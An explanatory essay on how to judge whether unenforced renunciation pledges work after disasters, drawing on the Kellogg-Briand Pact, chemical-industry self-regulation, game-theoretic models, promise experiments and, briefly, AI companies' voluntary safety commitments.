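# How well unenforced renunciation pledges work after a catastrophe

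## What is an unenforced renunciation pledge, and how can anyone tell whether it worked?

On 27 August 1928, ten years after the First World War, fifteen governments signed a treaty in Paris condemning war as a way of settling international disputes and renouncing it "as an instrument of national policy". The *General Treaty for the Renunciation of War (Kellogg-Briand Pact)* (1928) created no inspectorate or court and set no penalty for a government that went to war anyway.

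A renunciation pledge is a public promise to stop doing something, or never to do it. After a catastrophe, governments and companies often renounce the practice that people blame for it. A pledge is unenforced when nobody has both the power and the duty to penalize those who break it.

A conduct pledge is a public promise to continue an activity more safely or responsibly. One example is Responsible Care, the programme that the American chemical industry launched in 1989 after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A moratorium is a renunciation that lasts for a limited time or until a stated condition is met, as when a laboratory halts a line of experiments until outside experts have reviewed the risks.

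Renunciations are usually easier to judge than conduct pledges, because the renounced act either happens or does not. Responsible Care's pollution code, a conduct pledge, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but, as King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, did not state how much. A company could have met that requirement by using less office paper.

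### Legal form, verification and enforcement

The labels "binding" and "voluntary" often blur three separate features of a pledge. Legal form is whether the pledge creates a legal obligation. Verification is any way for someone other than the promiser to find out whether the pledge is kept. Enforcement is a penalty for breach that someone has the power and the duty to impose. Guzman (2003), writing on agreements between states, treats treaty status, compulsory dispute resolution and monitoring as separate tools, each of which increases what a state loses by violating an agreement.

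The 1928 pact was a formal treaty with no enforcement. The 33/50 Program, a conduct pledge that followed no particular disaster, was also unenforced, but it was informal and fairly easy to check. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began writing to chief executives, asking them to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Roughly 1,300 companies agreed. A company faced no penalty for declining or for dropping out later (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011, *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*). But plants already had to report their emissions to a federal register, the Toxics Release Inventory, so outsiders could track releases of the 17 chemicals.

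Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, found that some agreements create intrusive monitoring systems, some rely on self-reporting, which is often unreliable, and others have no monitoring at all. Penalties can also go unused. The chemical manufacturers' association had a stated policy of expelling members that persistently ignored Responsible Care, but it had never expelled one for that reason when King and Lenox wrote.

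On 29 September 2026, the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on the control of their most capable AI models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. This conduct pledge provides for outside verification, but it created no new regulatory requirements, and President Trump described it as morally binding.

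### The parts of a pledge

What a pledge can achieve depends a good deal on its wording: whom it binds, which act it rules out, how long it lasts, what exceptions it allows, and who can see a breach.

It is often hard to tell who a pledge binds. Under the 33/50 Program, the EPA recognised a parent company as a participant even if only one of its plants took part, so the other plants could share the credit without changing anything.

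The commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 illustrate the next two parts. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, report that the July version covered only models more powerful than any the industry had yet released. A company some way behind the leaders could therefore have released one new model after another without the promise covering any of them. In September, when eight more companies signed, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the signing company's own best. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force.

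A pledge can have exceptions that are not labeled as exceptions. The states that signed the 1928 pact renounced war "in their relations with one another", so their pledge did not cover wars against states that had not signed.

Who can see a breach depends on the act as well as on the arrangements for inspection. A war is hard to hide, but outsiders cannot easily observe how well a company secures its model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained AI model), and companies have good reasons to keep the details private. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies using only public documents. The average score for weight security was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those companies may have had weak security, and others may have published nothing about it. Readers cannot tell which from the scores, because nobody had set up a mechanism to monitor the commitments.

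### Compliance and effect

Suppose 100 companies pledge to give up a practice, and 80 of them have avoided it five years later. Compliance, meaning behaviour that matches the pledge for any reason, is 80%. Now suppose that 70 of 100 similar companies that never pledged have avoided it too. The effect of the pledge is the difference between what the pledgers did and what they would have done without it. Taken at face value, these figures imply an effect of at most 10 percentage points, since 70% of the pledgers would have avoided the practice anyway.

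The words "at most" rest on an assumption, namely that companies willing to sign were, if anything, readier than the rest to give the practice up. In general,

observed gap = effect of the pledge + difference that existed already.

If 76 of the 100 pledgers would have abstained without any pledge, the pledge accounts for only 4 points of the 10-point gap, and the other 6 reflect an existing difference between the groups. If the pledgers were less inclined to abstain than the other group, and only 65 would have done so without the pledge, the effect is 15 points and the simple comparison understates it. The gap could also be due to chance. With 100 companies on each side, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 22 points, so a study of this size could not rule out that the pledge had no effect.

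International legal rules often have high compliance but no effect. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, gives the example of the whaling treaties, which for most of their history set total quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch. Recorded compliance was nearly perfect (though the Soviet Union was later found to have falsified its figures), but the treaties changed almost nobody's hunting. Rules can also have an effect when compliance is low. Most drivers break speed limits, but the limits probably still slow traffic. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a duty to drive reasonably, the share of drivers going above 80 miles per hour rose from 2% to 5% in the first months, though most of the fast drivers came from out of state.

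Those who make a pledge also choose what to promise. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that a good record of treaty compliance may mean only that states sign treaties they expect to find easy. It compares governments to school orchestras after a budget cut, which may rehearse less but make no more mistakes because they have switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn. The paper therefore considers how "deep" an agreement is, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Even perfect compliance with a shallow pledge is weak evidence about whether a deep one would be kept.

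### Four ways to misjudge a pledge

The most common mistake is to credit a pledge with restraint that would have happened anyway. Over the life of the 33/50 Program, releases and transfers of the 17 chemicals it targeted fell by 47%, and the EPA announced that the programme had met its final goal a year early. Part of that success came from measuring against 1988, three years before the programme existed. Vidovic and Khanna compared plants within participating companies and found that making a plant-level commitment was not associated with lower emissions.

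Their design could miss an effect if a company's promise influenced all of its plants, including those that never wrote to the EPA. Another study, which also included plants of companies outside the programme, did find a significant decline among participants. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that scholars disagree about voluntary pollution programmes, with some considering them quite effective and others useless or worse.

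Adverse selection is the tendency of those with the most to hide to join a scheme that has no way to separate good members from bad. King and Lenox describe such a scheme as a smoke screen that makes companies look alike, which benefits poor performers most. They distinguish this from moral hazard, where a member adopts the outward form of a standard but skips the work. Moral hazard means that the pledge did little, whereas adverse selection makes members look bad even if the pledge improved them, because they started from further behind.

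Substitution means keeping to the letter of a pledge while achieving the same end by means it does not cover. A plant that had promised to cut 17 listed chemicals could switch to an unlisted one that was just as poisonous. It would then keep its pledge without making its neighbours any safer. Evaluators can detect this by measuring the harm as well as the named act, for instance by adding up all of a plant's emissions and weighting each chemical by its toxicity. This is harder for a renunciation of weapons or of a financial practice, because there are many possible substitutes and nobody keeps a register of them.

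A pledge can also look successful because it is judged too early. Raustiala warns against "snapshot" judgements, citing the former Soviet states, which complied perfectly with many environmental treaties in the 1990s because their factories had closed. That compliance was likely to end when their economies recovered.

A written pledge can change over time too. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of the safety frameworks in which AI developers set out how they will handle dangerous models, and found that 75% of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. An AI system did the first round of coding and Zhu individually reviewed about a third of the entries, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Even so, a developer that fully complies with this year's text may be doing less than it promised two years ago, and a single count of compliance would not show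 the difference.

### How researchers build the missing comparison

Nobody can observe what a pledger would have done without the pledge. The methods below are ways of estimating it.

A before-and-after comparison sets the pledger's behaviour after the pledge against its behaviour before. It is easy to make, but it fails whenever behaviour was already changing. In the American chemical industry, toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by an average of 6% a year between 1990 and 2001 across both members and non-members of the Responsible Care programme, according to the working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger. A member that looked only at its own record would have seen steady progress and might well have credited the programme.

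A comparison group accounts for trends that affect both groups, provided its members resemble the pledgers. Researchers can achieve this by matching each pledger with non-pledgers who were much the same before the promise. Rosenbaum, in *Patient Teenagers?*, did this for American adolescents who had pledged to abstain from sex until marriage. No disaster prompted these personal promises, but they are unenforced renunciations with unusually rich data. Before matching, 64% of pledgers attended church at least weekly, against 36% of non-pledgers, so a raw comparison would largely have reflected religious differences. Rosenbaum matched 289 pledgers with 645 non-pledgers and checked how similar the groups were on 128 characteristics. Five years after the pledge, the two groups did not differ in premarital sex, and 82% of the pledgers denied ever having pledged.

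*Virginity Pledges Among the Willing* (2008), by contrast, found that pledging went with a delay in first sex. It followed a different national sample for three years and also adjusted for earlier differences. The shorter follow-up may explain part of the disagreement, but the samples and methods also differed. Matching can only balance traits that researchers have measured, and surveys may miss a private intention to abstain.

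Researchers use instrumental variables to deal with such hidden differences. They look for something that pushes a company towards joining but has no other influence on the outcome under study. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give the example of a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey that comes under local pressure to clean up. The pressure gives Dow more reason to join Responsible Care, and joining makes every Dow plant a member, including one in Louisiana. Because the Louisiana plant became a member for reasons unrelated to Louisiana, its later emissions are a fairer test of membership.

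Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of every 100 plants with a sister plant under pressure are members, compared with 20 of every 100 without one, and that plants in the first group emit 2 tonnes less on average. The pressure changed membership for only 40 plants in 100, so those 40 must account for the whole difference, and membership is estimated to cut emissions by 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5 tonnes per plant. The estimate is wrong if the pressure also affects emissions in Louisiana other than through membership, for example if engineers in New Jersey develop a cleaner process that Dow then installs everywhere. The two economists assumed there were no such spillovers, and tested whether their various instruments gave compatible answers. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms.

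Few renunciations offer numbers like that. When most of the relevant parties sign at about the same time, as the leading powers did in 1928, there is hardly anyone left to compare them with, and those who stayed out may have changed their behaviour because the others signed. Analysts then have to rely on counterfactual reasoning, which Raustiala describes as comparing the outcome with the analyst's best guess about what would have happened otherwise. The guess is better when independent evidence supports it, such as what the pledger was doing before the catastrophe, whether it had already lost interest in the practice, and what its officials wrote at the time about why they held back.

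## Why would anyone keep a promise that nobody enforces, and what does a disaster change?

Any guess about what a government or company would have done without its pledge depends on why it might keep one. Economists usually start from the sceptical view that a promise nobody enforces should change nothing.

Suppose two rival companies each profit from a dangerous practice. If both give it up, each earns 3 a year. If both carry on, accidents and public distrust leave each with 1. If only one gives it up, it loses its customers to the other and earns 0, while the other earns 5. Each company therefore earns more by carrying on, whether its rival gives the practice up (5 rather than 3) or carries on too (1 rather than 0). So both carry on and earn 1, although both would prefer 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

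If the companies exchange promises first, the four payoffs stay the same. Each company still does better by carrying on, and each knows the other does too. Economists call such messages cheap talk because there is no penalty for sending them or acting against them. Two companies that meet only once and care only about these payoffs will promise to stop and then carry on.

The conclusion changes if a company that carries on alone earns 2 instead of 5, perhaps because its customers leave. It then prefers to abstain if its rival abstains, and to carry on if its rival does. This is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, and a promise can settle which one both companies expect. If each believes the other's promise to abstain, neither gains by breaking its own.

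*Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008) notes that experiments with coordination games have mostly supported this. *One bad apple spoils the barrel* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange) found that non-binding pledges made groups more likely to reach a target. Pledges helped most in "weakest-link" games, where the smallest contribution decides everyone's result, so a member who holds back also worsens their own.

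It is often unclear whether a government that signs a pledge is in a coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma, since governments in either position could sign the same text. A government that wants a weapon only because its neighbour might build one is in something close to a coordination game, and an exchange of promises may be all it needs. But if it would want the weapon even when its neighbour had none, it is in a prisoner's dilemma.

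### When the same parties meet again

Rival companies and neighbouring states usually deal with each other repeatedly. Let δ (delta) be today's value of a payoff of 1 in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is low for a pledger that is impatient or doubts it will still be in business or in office. Suppose each company keeps its pledge as long as the other does, and after any breach both return to the old practice for good.

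A company that keeps the pledge earns 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1−δ) today. A company that breaks it earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1−δ). Keeping the pledge pays if

3/(1−δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1−δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (5−3)/(5−1) = 0.5.

In the usual notation, the condition is δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P), where T is the payoff from breaking the pledge alone, R is the payoff when both keep it, and P is the payoff when neither does. S, the payoff from being the only one to abstain, is 0 here and does not appear in the condition. Nobody in this example has a duty to punish, because the penalty for breaking the pledge is that the rival also returns to the old practice, which it would do in its own interest.

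This result depends on several assumptions, including that the companies don't both know which round is the last. If they do, they have no reason to hold back in that round, and therefore none in the round before, and so on back to the first. Even when the assumptions hold, repetition doesn't guarantee restraint, because it is also a stable outcome for both companies never to hold back. A public pledge can help, as it does in a coordination game, by letting each company know which outcome to expect.

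The threat in the calculation is also harsher than most real ones. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) reports that people in experiments pay to punish those who break agreements but do not abandon cooperation for good after a single breach. Companies must be more patient to keep the pledge when the punishment is milder. If the old practice returned for only two rounds before both companies went back to abstaining, δ would have to be at least 0.62. If it returned for one round, no company that discounted the future at all would keep the pledge.

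Visibility matters as much as patience. Suppose a breach stays hidden for k rounds, during which the company that broke its pledge collects 5 each time. The condition becomes

δ^k ≥ (T−R)/(T−P) = 0.5.

If a breach comes to light after one round, the condition for keeping the pledge is the one already derived. If discovery takes four rounds, δ must be at least about 0.84, and if it takes ten, about 0.93. A company whose δ is 0.8 would keep a pledge if a breach would surface within three rounds, but break it if discovery took four. An inspector with no power to punish could therefore change the company's decision by shortening the delay. The calculation assumes that the rival cannot infer the breach from its own poor results. That is reasonable for lax security or a secret weapons programme, but less so for a breach that takes away the rival's customers.

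Even when other people can see that a promise has been broken, they can have trouble telling a genuine emergency from an excuse. Li and Matouschek's *Making and Breaking Promises when their Costs Are Private Information* analyses this problem in a repeated relationship where only the promiser knows how burdensome the promise would be to keep.

### Reputation, guilt and the threat of regulation

A rival is seldom the only one who can punish a breach. Customers can buy elsewhere, skilled staff can resign, and voters can remove a government that has broken its word. None of them has a duty to do so, so the pledge is still unenforced. In the example above, the company earns 2 more in the first round by breaking its pledge than by keeping it. If it expects to lose more than 2 in sales and recruitment as a result, it will keep the pledge even if it meets its rival only once. The loss depends on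 whether people notice the breach, care about it and have an alternative, so a customer with only one supplier has little leverage.

Some people also keep promises because breaking them feels wrong, even when nobody is watching. But that feeling is personal, so the successor of an official who made a promise may not feel bound by it.

Companies may also promise restraint to head off a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett set out the theory in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). Campaigners have to spend money and time to get a law passed, so an industry can stop them by doing just enough that a law is no longer worth the effort. Suppose, for illustration, that a law would be worth 6 to campaigners and would cost them 4 to win. If the industry voluntarily takes steps worth 2 to them, the law would add only 4, which is no more than the campaign would cost. The industry has then avoided the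 law by giving campaigners a third of what it would have been worth to them.

The three economists found that American companies cut toxic releases more where conservation groups had more members, which they took as a measure of the threat of regulation. Membership may also reflect other pressures, since members are customers and neighbours too. If the theory is right, though, the industry's motive lasts only while campaigners could plausibly win.

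### What people do in experiments

Experimenters can test whether promises still affect people when there are no rivals, customers or legislators. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) paired students anonymously for a single game. Player A could opt out, in which case each received $5, or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave A $12 five times out of six. A also received nothing if the roll failed, and nobody told A what B had chosen, so B could hide a selfish choice.

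Without messages, 44% of B players chose to roll, compared with 67% when B could first write A a note. In a second version, where opting out paid each player $7, 25% rolled without messages and 49% when B could write. Notes from A to B made no difference, so the effect came from B's own words.

Across the two versions, 79% of players who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who could write but made no promise. Generous people may simply be more likely to promise, which the sessions without messages help to check. In those sessions 34% rolled, compared with 57% of all players who could write, a difference of 23 points. Only 53% of those who could write made a promise. If notes without a promise had no effect, promising raised the chance of rolling by about 23 ÷ 0.53 = 43 points, nearly the whole 46-point gap between those who promised and those who didn't. The groups were small,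 with around 90 players each.

Other researchers dispute how far this result extends. In the trust game reported in *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?*, people who made promises were again more trustworthy than those who did not. But average cooperation did not fall when the experimenters allowed messages and ruled out promises. In that game, promises seem to have shown who would have cooperated anyway.

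The form of the promise also appears to matter. In their later experiment, Charness and Dufwenberg gave B a choice between a blank sheet and one printed with "I promise to choose Roll". B was trusted and then chose Roll in 29% of pairs, compared with 25% when there were no messages and 50% when B wrote the note. (Their earlier paper reported 20% for the same no-message sessions.) The instructions for the printed version stressed that the promise was not binding, which may account for some of the difference from B's own notes.

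Standard wording sometimes works. *Why a Simple Promise Makes People More Honest* (Urban, 2025) describes experiments with 7,200 people in Norway and the United States who could win $100 by claiming to have guessed a die roll correctly. They made the guess in their heads, so nobody could catch a liar. About 28% lied, and asking people to promise honesty first cut this by 7 percentage points. The promise had no effect when the experimenters had already selected "Yes" for them. A chief executive who signs a text that others drafted may be closer to that case than to the student composing a note, though nobody has tested this on chief executives.

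Psychologists and economists disagree about why people keep such promises. Charness and Dufwenberg favour guilt at disappointing someone, because B players who rolled believed more strongly than other B players that A expected them to. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, designed an experiment to separate this guilt from a preference for keeping one's word, and found that other people's expectations could not account for the effect of promising. If guilt depends on expectations, it weakens when the public stops believing a pledge, while a preference for keeping one's word would survive.

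Audiences matter even in these anonymous settings. In *Promises, image concerns, and excuses* (2025), paired participants could promise each other to choose £6 each over £10 for themselves and nothing for their partner. In some sessions a computer might take the decision away at an unpredictable moment, which gave anyone who chose the £10 a plausible excuse. Significantly more people broke their promises when they had that excuse, so some participants were protecting their image. Others apparently meant what they had said, because cooperation was still higher than in sessions without promises.

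### Agreements in groups

Most renunciation pledges involve more than two parties. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) studied groups drawing on a shared resource, the laboratory equivalent of a fishery. In each round, participants divided tokens between a safe option and the resource, which paid well when lightly used and badly when heavily used. The figures below come from Ostrom's later summary and cover the harder version of the game, in which each person had 25 tokens and could do more damage. They also include experiments in which groups could choose their own fines.

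| What the group could do | Share of the maximum return | Rate of defection |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | −3% | no agreement to break |
| Talk before every round | 62% | 13% |
| Fine each other, without talking | 39%, but the cost of fines cancelled the gain | no agreement to break |
| Talk once, then fine each other | 85%, or 69% after the cost of fines | not given |
| Agree on limits and on their own fines (four groups) | 93% | 4% |
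| Decline to make such an agreement (two groups) | 56% | 42% |

Groups that could only talk earned well over half of what they could have, and more than groups that could only impose fines. Participants who talked could see that someone had broken the agreement but not who. They scolded the unknown culprit anyway ("some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon"), and often that was enough to make the culprit comply again. When each person had only 10 tokens, there was less to gain by cheating, and groups that talked earned close to the maximum and broke their agreements 5% of the time.

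The last two rows are weaker evidence than they look, because the groups chose whether to adopt fines, and members of the two that declined may have trusted each other less to begin with. Still, the groups that made promises and attached penalties to them did best.

Broader reviews also find that communication increases cooperation. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 estimates and found an average increase of about one standard deviation, enough to put a typical group that talks ahead of roughly 84% of groups that do not. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. *Reward, punishment, and cooperation*, a separate review of 187 estimates, found effects of 0.70 for punishments and 0.51 for rewards. Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in *Institutions and Cooperation*, drew on six decades of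 studies and found that sanctions and communication raised cooperation more than any other feature they examined.

However, communication involves much more than making promises. People who talk also work out what the problem is, get to know each other and threaten each other with disapproval. Results have been much less encouraging in experiments where participants could only pledge a number.

Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, put 371 participants into groups of three. Each person chose how much to produce, and a higher group total raised everyone's risk of a "disaster" that wiped out their income for the round. Self-interested players would produce 25.8 units each, with a 60% risk of disaster. The group would do best at 19.2 units each, with a 33% risk.

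In some sessions, participants pledged a ceiling on their own production, voted on the group's pledges and chose whether to join the agreement. Of these participants, 85% joined, and they kept within their ceilings 90% of the time. But average production was 23.6 units, compared with 23.5 in sessions without pledges. As in a shallow treaty, the average ceiling of 25.4 units was close to what self-interested players would have produced anyway, and only a third of pledges were below what the person had been producing before. Adding a fine for exceeding the ceiling raised compliance to 98% but did not lower production.

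Having participants judge one another does not reliably increase contributions. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, let participants grade each other's behaviour, and according to Del Ponte and colleagues the grades had no significant effect on contributions. Koch and Lange (2026), in *Making and breaking promises*, added uncertainty about what it would cost to keep the pledge, and participants pledged cautiously. A review stage led people to promise more, but not necessarily to contribute more. When costs were uncertain, review improved contributions only in groups whose members all faced the same costs. Participants mostly graded each other on how much they gave and took little account of what giving had cost them. Groups with unequal costs are the more realistic case, because governments and companies differ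 widely in what a given renunciation would cost them.

### What a disaster adds

A disaster changes the incentives to keep a promise. Journalists and legislators begin to look into a practice they had ignored, so a breach is likely to come to light sooner and have worse consequences. Outsiders who cannot tell one company from another blame the whole industry, as they did with chemical manufacturers after Bhopal, so each company has a stake in how its rivals behave. Laws that had seemed out of reach become plausible.

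The same pressure also makes it attractive to promise without meaning it. *The Pledging Puzzle* (Andreoni and Serra-Garcia, 2019) explains this with a model of charitable giving. Refusing a request is unpleasant, and pledging now and backing out later postpones the unpleasantness. In the paper's experiment, the option to pledge had almost no effect on giving by itself. When the experimenters sent pledgers a thank-you email within an hour, the share who followed through a week later rose by 15 percentage points. *Do pledges lead to more volunteering?* (Capra, Jiang and Su, 2022) likewise found that the option to pledge made people less likely to refuse at once, but so many backed out later that volunteering did not change overall. A minister or chief executive facing cameras after an accident has much stronger reasons to avoid saying no, and can hope that far fewer people will be watching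 when the promise falls due.

That hope is often realistic. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle of public attention. Experts and campaigners may know about a problem for years before a dramatic event alarms the public, which then demands a quick solution. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost and how many of them benefit from the existing arrangement. Some become discouraged or bored, another issue takes over, and attention settles at a lower level.

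Suppose the gain from breaking a pledge is 2, the difference between 5 and 3 in the first example. Suppose also that breaking it immediately after the disaster would bring a penalty of 4, through lost business and harsher laws, and that this penalty halves every year.

| Years since the disaster | Penalty for breach | Gain from breach | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | keep the pledge |
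| 1 | 2 | 2 | no difference |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | break it |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | break it |

The pledge is no longer worth keeping after the first year, although neither its wording nor the practice it covers has changed. A disaster twice as shocking, with an initial penalty of 8, would extend that by only one year. Slower forgetting has a larger effect. If the initial penalty stayed the same but halved every five years instead of every year, the pledge would be worth keeping for five years. Real attention does not fade this smoothly, and a second accident would raise the penalty again. The example also leaves out the continuing value of a rival's restraint, which could keep the pledge worthwhile after the public has lost interest.

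Critics of voluntary pledges argue that if legislators drop a bill because of a pledge, the pledge may replace a law that would have outlasted the public's attention, and that by the time companies abandon the pledge, the chance to legislate has gone. This argument assumes that the bill would have passed and that somebody would have enforced it. Where either is doubtful, a pledge that works for a year or two could be better than the realistic alternative.

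The experiments offer little direct evidence on how disasters change behaviour. In the game run by Del Ponte and colleagues, people who had just suffered a disaster cut their production by an average of 0.4 units, less than 2% of what they were producing. The fall occurred mainly in sessions with pledges. The disaster was only a lost round of earnings in a half-hour game, which is a poor substitute for a war or a fatal gas leak.

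### Can a disaster change things for good?

The opposing view is that a great shock can cause lasting changes in institutions or in what people think acceptable. Downs himself observed that agencies and programmes created during the burst of enthusiasm usually survive it and often continue to have some effect. In the example, the penalty would then fall towards some level above zero. If a new agency, a permanent campaign group or a watchful press kept it at 2.5 or higher, whoever made the pledge would never gain by breaking it.

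A disaster might also reduce the gain from a breach. Engineers may develop a safer method, or a generation of officials may come to find the old practice repugnant. If the gain fell from 2 to 0.2, the fading penalty would outweigh it for more than four years. If it fell to zero, the pledger would have no wish to go back, and restraint would last indefinitely. But the pledge would have little to do with that restraint unless making the promise had helped change people's minds.

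Telling these accounts apart requires comparing the pledger's behaviour with a dated measure of attention, such as newspaper coverage or the number of bills before a legislature, because how long a pledge lasted is not enough to distinguish them. If restraint weakens as coverage falls and recovers after each new accident, a fading penalty is the likelier explanation. If restraint continues through long periods with little or no coverage, something more durable probably sustains it. Staff changes are also useful evidence, since a rule that survives the departure of everyone who remembers the disaster has presumably become part of training, budgets or the law.

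Pledgers' hidden behavior is even better evidence of their motives. A company that fears only exposure has no reason to avoid hidden breaches, or substitutes that its promise does not cover, but one whose managers have come to see the practice as wrong should avoid both.

Even a long record of restraint may not show why a pledger kept its promise, because a pledger that never stood to profit from breaking it would have behaved the same way whatever its reasons. The most useful cases are those where the public had stopped paying attention, the old practice had become tempting again, and somebody recorded what the pledger decided.

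## Did renouncing war in 1928 change what states did?

The Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 renounced war itself, which is about as ambitious as a renunciation pledge can be. The 1925 ban on gas warfare had covered only one class of weapon. Within a few years several signatories had strong reasons to break the pact, and historians can read what some of their officials wrote at the time.

The pact grew out of revulsion at the First World War. In *Roundtable XXI-15* (Jackson, Gorman and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of a book about the pact, the political scientist John Mueller points out that serious writers often praised war as heroic or cleansing before 1914 but rarely did after 1918. Governments first acted on this change in attitude by founding the League of Nations, whose members promised to submit disputes to peaceful settlement before going to war.

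The United States never joined the League. In the late 1920s it discussed a defence alliance with France, and when that came to nothing the two governments turned to a simple promise not to fight each other. The American secretary of state, Frank Kellogg, then opened the promise to everyone. (Peter Jackson, who introduces the roundtable, doubts that France still wanted a conventional alliance by then.)

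The pact's supporters disagreed about enforcement. Salmon Levinson, a Chicago lawyer who had long campaigned to outlaw war, believed that law could change people's habits without armed force behind it. James Shotwell, a historian at Columbia University, hoped the pact would lead the United States into a system of sanctions against aggressors. Both men could support a text that left out enforcement, and the Senate approved it by 85 votes to 1. Eventually 63 countries joined.

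### What the signatories agreed to

The *Kellogg-Briand Pact* (1928) has two operative articles. In Article I the governments condemned and renounced war, and in Article II they agreed never to seek to settle any dispute "except by pacific means". The closing clauses required the US government to send out certified copies and to telegraph the other parties whenever a new one ratified. The pact gave nobody a duty to investigate, judge or punish a breach.

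Neither article mentions self-defence, but Kellogg told the Senate that the treaty would not interfere with it. According to *How Not to End War* (Glennon, 2017), Kellogg thought there was no need to write the right down because it was so basic to statehood that no government could sign it away. He also said that the United States could still enforce the Monroe Doctrine, under which it claimed a right to police the Western Hemisphere.

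Each government could decide for itself whether it was acting in self-defence, because there was no court to rule on the claim. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, later a Nazi, argued that the exceptions let signatories fight whenever they liked and still denounce their enemies for breaking the pact.

### The first decade

Japan ratified the pact in July 1929. In September 1931 its army began to seize Manchuria, in north-eastern China. Henry Stimson, Kellogg's successor, notified Japan and China that the United States would not recognise any situation brought about by violating the pact, and the League soon took the same position. Japan stayed in Manchuria until its defeat in 1945.

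A reviewer in Just Security searched for mentions of the pact in the secret diary of Kido Koichi, who was an aide to Emperor Hirohito and distrusted the army's expansionists. During the Manchurian crisis, Kido wrote nothing about the pact or about breaking a promise. He worried about coups, a renegade army and punishment by the League. He also took some note of Stimson's statement, which was based on the pact and added to his worry about what other countries might do to Japan. The reviewer calls this one quick test, and one courtier's diary cannot settle what Japan's generals thought.

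Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, and the League's response did not stop it. Japan and China were fighting a full-scale war by 1937, and Germany attacked Poland in 1939. As Glennon recounts, Italy's representatives spent weeks arguing that Ethiopia was the aggressor, and Hitler claimed self-defence against Poland. Ireland was the only one of the fifteen original signatories to stay out of the Second World War.

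The pact may even have made matters worse. Stephen Wertheim, another reviewer in the roundtable, suggests that the great powers outlawed war to freeze gains they had already made, which gave Germany, Italy and Japan a reason to seize territory before it was too late. He offers this as a plausible reading, and other motives for expansion were already strong.

### The case that the pact worked later

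Yale law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro accept that the pact failed to prevent the war. But in *The Internationalists* (2017), they argue that it ended states' main reason for fighting, which was to take land.

They compiled more than 800 transfers of territory between states from 1816 to 2014 and counted those that involved force. Most of their figures come from the roundtable and their Gulf News article, *Outlawing war, it actually worked*. Political scientist Seva Gunitsky reports their rate of 1.15 conquests a year for 1929–1948 in *The False Dawn of International Law*, his review of the book for War on the Rocks.

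| Period | Conquests per year | Land taken per year | A state's yearly chance of suffering a conquest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1928 | 1.21 | 295,486 km² | 1.33% |
| 1929–1948 | 1.15 | slightly less than before | not given |
| After 1948 | 0.26 | 14,950 km² | 0.17% |

A state could expect to lose territory about once every 75 years at a risk of 1.33% a year, and about once every 590 years at 0.17%. Some of that improvement reflects the growing number of states, since conquests per year fell by 79% between the first period and the last, while the risk to each state fell by 87%. The amount of land taken fell by 95%.

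The proposed mechanism starts with legal title to conquered land. Before 1928, a state that seized a province became its lawful owner, even if its excuse for the war was weak. Hathaway and Shapiro argue that once war was illegal, force could no longer create ownership, and other governments had grounds to refuse to recognise a conquest, as Stimson did over Manchuria. A conqueror without recognised title has trouble selling what the territory produces or getting mail delivered there.

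The change also let neutral countries impose sanctions on only the aggressor, because the aggressor was now breaking the law. Previously, international law had required them to treat both sides in a war alike. In the two-company game, all this reduces T, the payoff from breaking the pledge alone.

Hathaway and Shapiro also point to the peace settlement. After 1945 the Allies reversed almost every conquest made since 1928, including those that predated the war in Europe. China recovered Manchuria, and Ethiopia regained its independence. Britain, France and the United States kept almost no conquered territory.

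### The break came twenty years late

By these figures, the rate of conquest fell by only 5% in the twenty years after the pact, and then by 77% after 1948. Gunitsky concludes in War on the Rocks that factors other than the pact started the decline.

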